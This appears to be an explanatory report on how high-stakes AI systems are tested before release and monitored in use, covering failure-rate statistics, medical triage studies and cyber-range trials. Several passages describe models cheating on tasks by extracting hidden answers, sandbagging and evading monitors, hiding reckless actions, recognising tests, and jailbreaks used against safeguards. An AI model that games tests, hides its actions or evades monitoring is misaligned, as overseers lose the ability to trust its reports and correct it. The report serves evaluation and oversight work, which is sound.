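# Testing High-Stakes AI Systems Before Release and Monitoring Them in Use

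## What a release decision needs to know

Whoever releases an AI system has to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Evidence for that judgement comes from before and during deployment. *Deployment* means any use with real consequences, including use inside the developer's own company before the public has access. *Pre-deployment evaluation* covers every test, simulation or expert probing of the system before deployment. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the collection and review of evidence about the system in real use.

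Tests before release are now common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why they are not enough. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so one good answer does not guarantee the next. And some models can recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

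A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, measured in units such as conversations, patients or miles. Ten dangerous answers give a *failure rate* of 1 percent if they occurred in a thousand conversations, but one in a million if they occurred in ten million. A failure rate holds only for stated *conditions of use*, meaning the users, tasks, tools and surroundings in which the system operates, and how often each occurs.

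### Release happens in steps

Developers often release a system in stages, first to their own staff, then to chosen partners, then to the public, and change it again with each update. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos models this way in 2026. It gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a review of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). In April Anthropic announced in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results, that it was withholding the model from general use because of a large increase in capabilities. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. That group had about 50 organisations before Anthropic enlarged it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

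On June 9, Anthropic moved to general release with a new model in two forms. The company said Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously at first, so some legitimate scientific requests would go to an older model, but it expected to divert fewer of them as testing continued after launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September 1, the company had updated both forms, again with one version for the public and one for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. At each point, Anthropic had a new decision to make, with different people exposed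 and more evidence available.

Internal use belongs in this sequence too, though it is easy to leave out because no customer is involved. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview broadly and with less frequent human interaction than earlier models. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model in rare cases took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes appeared to hide this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the most advanced systems often enter internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

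Laws differ on what counts as deployment. Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. But the law also requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments when deciding on extensive internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "putting into service" to include supply for a company's own use. A temporary test in real-world conditions does not count as putting into service if it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trial could therefore be a test in law but still be deployment for safety purposes, because its patients bear the consequences.

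### Two senses of high stakes

An AI system is high-stakes if one or a few failures can cause severe or irreversible harm. The term covers two situations that call for different evidence.

In medicine and driving, a failure such as a missed heart attack or a crash can kill, but the hospital and the road network keep operating. Because the harm from each failure is limited, a regulator can ask whether the system fails less often than the clinicians or drivers it would assist or replace, and may accept a failure rate above zero.

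For some systems, a single failure would be unacceptable. California's *Senate Bill 53* defines "catastrophic risk" as a model's material contribution, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Suppose a model holds ten million conversations a day and fails once in a million, or about ten times a day. That rate might be tolerable if each failure is a piece of bad medical advice, depending on what advice people would otherwise have had, but not if each is a catastrophe as the bill defines it, because the first could be expected within hours.

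The number of deaths alone does not determine which situation applies. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal in established risk management, and under that goal even one death is unacceptable. Both situations can also arise with the same general-purpose model, which may answer questions about a sore throat in one conversation and about a pathogen in the next.

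The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a definition of the opposite case. A setting is low-stakes, in Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021), if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The formal version has three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected value that any one output can make, provided the system behaves well from then on. Let *k* be the delay, in decisions, before developers can have retrained the system on what has happened. Over *T* decisions, the goal is to lose no more than a constant multiple of

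ρ*k*√*T*

compared with a system that acts as its operators would want throughout. The permitted loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks. With ρ = 1, *k* = 100 and the constant set to one, it is 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million.

This is why developers can rely so heavily on retraining in a low-stakes setting. When users or tasks change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and the total damage stays small. The argument fails once ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is large relative to everything at stake. It also requires an objective that scores outputs correctly, and it assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simpler class of learning problems than neural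 networks, though Christiano expects something similar for them on heuristic grounds. Retraining may also be too slow in practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that deployed models have to be fixed faster than full retraining allows. Christiano also did not equate low stakes with safety, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

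Emergency medicine is not low-stakes in this sense, because one wrong answer can kill a patient. But as in low-stakes cases, the hospital and the developer can still notice the error and correct it after a missed emergency.

### Four claims about an AI that advises on triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is giving a patient less urgent advice than their condition requires, and over-triage is giving more urgent advice than it requires. Evidence about an AI that triages patients may support a claim about what the system can do, what it tends to do, how often it fails in use, or how its use affects patients' outcomes. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

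**What it can do.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*) that it under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies. They had tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52 percent represents 33 of 64 responses to only four cases, covering two conditions (asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes).

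Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six leading general models on the 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, every model recommended the emergency department for both ketoacidosis cases in every run. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma case of their own. It never chose the emergency option in 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words. A model that succeeds at a task under any fair condition can do that task, so failure in one format is weak evidence that it can't. Developers can check for such abilities before release, provided they test more than one format.

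The people deciding on a release need to know what the system tends to do, because it may recognise danger and still give bad advice. In one of Ramaswamy's cases, according to DHInsights, ChatGPT Health described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation and then told the patient to wait. Its advice also shifted towards less urgent care when the case description played down the symptoms. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift, which would raise a 10 percent chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57 percent.

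Measured tendencies depend heavily on how testers ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the medical facts of the 60 cases fixed and varied the wording and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Advice within the acceptable range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
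| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every one of the "failures" behind the 50 percent figure was advice that the graders put in the category "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Typically the model had told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test or symptom passed a certain threshold. Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of the prose answers to patient-style messages made more urgent care conditional on information the model lacked, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. The test ended before anyone could reply. An OpenAI spokesperson made a related objection to the original study, saying that the product is meant for follow-up questions, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The objection is fair, but it does not show that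 the longer conversation ends well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests with scripted patient replies, which a developer could run before release. The results would be closer to how the model behaves in real use, but would not be guaranteed to match it.

The people deciding on release need to know how often the system will fail in use, but none of the percentages in the table is a failure rate among real patients. Testers choose what share of their test cases are emergencies, and real patients leave things out or describe them badly. It can be hard to establish even how many people use the system. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day using the product for health advice, whereas the company's spokesperson said ChatGPT Health was open to only a limited number of users. The larger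 figure presumably covers ChatGPT as a whole. If one in 10,000 of those 40 million people received dangerous advice, 4,000 people a day would be affected, and the developer might never learn what happened to them.

A hospital is better placed to count missed cases, because it later learns which patients needed critical care. The medical website iatroX reports results from a *NEJM AI* study of a tool that supports triage decisions in emergency departments, covering 174,648 visits at three sites. After the tool was introduced, the share of critical-care patients identified at triage rose from 78.8 to 83.1 percent, so the share missed fell from about 21 to 17 percent. Before release, a developer can only forecast such numbers, for instance by running a model on old patient records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four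 studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill above one who did not. The number of missed patients also depends on how high a risk score must be before staff act on it, which the AUC does not specify. Under assumed thresholds, the review projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

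**Effect on patient outcomes.** Patients can ignore correct advice, and false alarms can crowd an emergency department and delay care for others, so only a comparison of what happens to patients with and without the system can show whether it helps. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults equally among AI-supported triage and two standard methods. The odds of death in the department were 61 percent lower with AI support than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard methods, and the complication rate was 4.42 percent rather than 10.25 percent. These are very large effects for a change in how staff prioritise patients, and they come from one hospital, so they need to be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on them. But the trial measured the outcomes that matter most to patients,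 which tests on written cases cannot do. Such evidence requires letting the AI's advice affect real care, as it did for about 6,000 people in this trial, so it does not exist before deployment, though a trial can obtain it before general release.

Anyone deciding whether to release a triage system, or to widen its use, therefore has to ask what each piece of evidence shows and how far it applies to later use. A score on written cases doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use or how many lives it will save. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the ChatGPT Health researchers plan to keep testing updated versions, because the product will change. While the answers are unknown, patients can be harmed whether or not a system is released, since a released system may wrongly tell a patient to wait and a withheld one might have caught a patient's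 emergency.

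## How much a record without failures can prove

A system can run for a long time without failing even if its failure rate is too high, so a clean record never shows that the rate is zero. It does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. The same arithmetic applies to testing before release and monitoring afterwards, since both count failures over some amount of exposure.

### The rule of three

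Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in one trial, such as one conversation or one mile. It gets through a single trial with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it gets through all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians often draw the line where a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

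*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 3 in 1,000, and halving it takes twice as many trials without a failure. The 99 percent bound is about 4.6/*n*.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what the 95 percent means: if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to say how plausible different rates were before the test.

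Under the rule's bound of 3/*n*, a system with no failures in *n* trials could still average three failures in the next *n*. A month without failures is therefore compatible with an average of three failures a month, whether the system handled a thousand conversations in that month or a billion.

### Miles and conversations

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US roads in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

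That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet would need if failures do occur:

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
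| The size of the rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Evidence about crashes arrives much sooner than evidence about deaths. But a car that crashes less often than human drivers doesn't necessarily kill people less often, because its crashes may be of a different kind.

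When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That total is comparable with 275 million, but Waymo accumulated those miles in deployment, with real consequences for passengers and other road users. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers could not gather enough evidence about deaths by test-driving before release. They recommended supplementing road tests with simulations and other methods, running pilot studies before widespread use, and writing regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

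Language models accumulate exposure much faster. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it on 1 million. The probability that the test finds nothing is

(1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

so the developer misses the problem about 90 percent of the time. A test of 10 million conversations would still miss it 37 percent of the time, and the developer would need about 30 million for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about ten times a day. The chance of a day without any failure is about 1 in 22,000.

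The test result was correct, but it did not show that no failures would occur in use. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 failures per million, which would allow 300 a day at this level of use.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That standard is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. In 1993, two papers argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software meets such a standard.

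Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program is likely to keep running after *t*₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that it lasts at least another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has run. An observer who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years of operation.

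Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the average wait is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

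Developers usually fix faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure rates after successive repairs and extended it to the required level. On that trend, finding just the last fault would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that show up often tend to be found early, leaving the rare ones for later. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

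Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. A language model is closer to this exception than flight software is, since a developer can run many conversations in parallel. But testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. To bring the upper bound down to one failure per billion conversations, they would have to generate and correctly judge about 3 billion conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, public use would produce that many in 30 days, but it would also expose people to the failure being tested for.

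Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up for the missing hours. A developer's track record helps only modestly. If all *n* earlier products met the requirement, an observer who knew nothing beforehand would put the probability that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92 percent after ten successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Backup programs written by separate teams make a system more reliable, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all these kinds of evidence with a long test without failures gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the combination to come close to showing that a system meets the billion-hour requirement.

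Engineers have responded by changing what they require of software. Aviation guidelines set no numerical limit on software errors and rely on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than was needed. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The British approach seems sounder because it relies on each component only for a level of reliability that testers can realistically check.

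### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. In practice, a developer will also have evidence from simulations, design reviews and component checks, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When the test produces no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, which few assessors could fully justify.

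In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the developer of a self-driving car aims for a fatality rate one hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets this goal, based on simulations and checks of simple backup systems that can stop the car safely. The assessor also assumes that the rate cannot be below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. These beliefs are partial because they don't specify how the probability is spread over the possible rates on either side of the goal.

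Infinitely many priors fit them. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the assessor's claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. After a clean record, this worst prior puts the whole 90 percent exactly at the engineering goal, because a safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record, which would raise confidence in the claim. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is the weakest evidence against this case.

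The last step is to update this prior with the *n* clean miles. Let θ be the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, ε the goal and *p* the human rate. The assessor can then have at least this much confidence in the claim:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

With θ at 90 percent, an assessor needs 69 million test miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ at 50 percent, the requirement is about 273 million, almost the same as under the rule of three, and at 10 percent it is 476 million. An assessor who is already 95 percent confident needs no test miles, so the reduction in test miles comes entirely from the evidence behind the prior.

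Strong earlier evidence can therefore make a test feasible, especially when the requirement is modest. Zhao and colleagues considered a vehicle in a restricted area that must fail less than once per 1,000 miles, with an engineering goal of once per 10,000. They found that 90 percent prior confidence reduced the test to under 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

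No number of miles without a death can justify a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that goal except for the physical minimum. A single death also greatly increases the number of miles needed to support a claim. With the same 90 percent prior confidence, the formula gives about 186 million miles without a death to support the claim that the fatality rate is below 4.12 per billion miles. With one death, Zhao and colleagues' figure is 3.9 billion, about twenty times as many. This is because the death changes the worst prior, which now puts the 90 percent at the physical minimum of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

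The assessor must also justify the 90 percent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would support it if eight earlier cars had all met the goal. But the goal is so strict that confirming it for even one car, by driving alone, would take about 27 billion miles without a failure. The confidence would therefore have to rest on other grounds, such as a backup system simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. For a large neural network without such a backup, 90 percent confidence in a very low failure rate would be hard to defend.

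### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, that test conditions match later use, that the system does not change, and that someone correctly records every failure.

Trials are not independent if one outcome affects or predicts the next. A sudden change in driving conditions, for example, can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. Repeating prompts causes a similar problem in tests of language models. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts 100 times each, and the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt. The million runs then count as only 10,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, not 3 in a million.

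If tests may not be independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference and allows for some chance that successes tend to follow successes. The assessor's guaranteed confidence at first rises with each clean test, but eventually falls. Even a very good system should fail sooner or later, so an extremely long clean run becomes less and less likely if the tests are independent. It remains likely if the tests are all too easy, or if the testers cannot recognise a failure. This is a worst-case result, but it suggests that after a long clean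 run, checking the tests may be more useful than running more of them.

A record without failures can also mislead if the test contains a different mix of tasks from later use. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million ordinary conversations, but once in 100,000 difficult ones. If difficult conversations make up 0.1 percent of the test and 1 percent of real use, the overall failure rate is more than five times as high in use as in the test. More testing with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the test, but not of the rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody knew how to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

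A system's record may no longer count after the system is changed, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and the old record contains no evidence about the new fault. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a redesign after a fatal failure could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. Strictly, the count starts again with every new version, though assessors can reuse part of the old evidence if they have grounds to believe that the new version is no worse.

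A record without failures proves less if some failures go unrecorded. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the rule of three limits the rate of *noticed* failures to 3/*n*, so the true rate could be as high as 30/*n*. The benchmark can also omit failures. Human drivers in the US had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock put the total at perhaps 382 when unreported crashes are included. A self-driving car whose crashes are all reported will look worse than it should when compared with the lower figure.

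Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its plan or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening in real danger. Telling these failures from correct decisions takes work, because a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had decided differently.

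Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record the number of failures but not their type. The missing information makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can make a large difference. In one of their cases, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. An assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignored it.

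With weaker prior evidence, the assessor who knew the type of mistake could never regain that confidence, because they could not rule out that a good monitor *never* makes one of the two types. If a mistake of that type then occurs, it proves under the worst prior that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes can reverse this. An assessor who knows only that one mistake occurred can suppose that it was the other type. Leaving out the type therefore makes the conclusion too optimistic, even though the method is designed to be cautious.

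For logs that lack this detail, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. This works only if the total number of failures is correct. Their analysis does not cover wrong labels or uncertain counts, both of which are likely when people judge large numbers of ambiguous events.

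## What controlled tests before release establish

Tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, rarely resemble ordinary use because testers choose hard or dangerous cases. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the models fail in use, but they can support other claims, depending on the test's design.

### Four test designs

A *fixed test set* consists of prompts that testers give to every model and grade in the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such "static evals" as a way to measure known risks. They are well suited to comparing versions of a model. For example, one OpenAI set uses *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, to request forbidden help with cyberattacks. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of these requests, while the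 older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

The newer model resists these prompts better, but an attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

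In *expert red-teaming*, experts in a field try to make the model fail, and change their approach as they learn. A single reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way. The number of failures found depends on the experts' skill and time as well as on the model, so it is weak evidence of how often users will encounter them. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds on new models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. A model that passes no longer has those known weaknesses, though it may have others.

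In a *dangerous-capability trial*, testers give the model a task that could cause serious harm in the real world, such as breaking into a company's network. They try to get its best performance, often with its safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas including long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

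In *automated auditing*, another AI model does the red-teamer's job, inventing situations and playing the user over many turns. A grader then checks the transcripts for bad behaviour. This covers far more situations than people could, but only the kinds that the auditing model comes up with, and the grader can miss failures. As with human red-teaming, an audit can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none.

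### Why a success proves more than a failure

A success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may have causes other than inability. In the asthma test described earlier, the cause was the required answer format. A model may also fail because it lacks tools, has too little time or refuses the task. Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance *elicitation*, and they rarely know when they have done enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more elicitation would raise the model's scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

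Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports outside cyber tests that show a large gain in ability over GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy ones, 30 percent of Medium and 39 percent of Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but that does not show that they are incapable of doing so. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

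Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

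| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust, so the independent test was inconclusive. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

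A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to do so. That ability still makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test less reassuring.

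### The UK test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

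AISI gave three OpenAI models the task of breaking in without human help:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before.

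The successes are more impressive because the testers had not planted a weakness for the models to find. But this also meant that if every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The two Astra models' successes showed that there was a way in, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures stronger evidence that it was too weak, provided that it started from the same position.

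Twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate at about 78 percent, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The rule of three uses the same reasoning. The bound applies only to Zero Energy under the test conditions, because repeated runs on one network provide little evidence about other networks, just as repeating one prompt provides little evidence about other prompts.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The result is strong evidence that the models can do this kind of work, but a test on one network cannot show that they can do it across many systems.

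It is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might have noticed and stopped the attack during the many hours it took. But at $168 per network, an attacker could afford to fail often. If defenders stopped 99 percent of attacks, attacking 1,000 similar networks would still produce about ten successes for $168,000. AISI's result does not show what share of attacks defenders would stop, or how often the models would have succeeded without the head start.

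The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are engaged. They describe what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Multiplying AISI's success rate by the 8.5 percent of jailbreak requests that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse would not show how often attacks succeed in public use. An attack takes many steps, any of which might trigger a refusal, but an attacker can disguise each step as harmless. To measure that rate, testers would have to attempt whole attacks on the public version with its safeguards on.

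### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. By contrast, a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would expose that tendency 80 percent of the time in a model that did not recognise it. Assume that a model without the tendency always passes. Let *a* be the probability that a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. Its probability of passing is

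*q* = *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

and the probability that a model which has passed is dangerous is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

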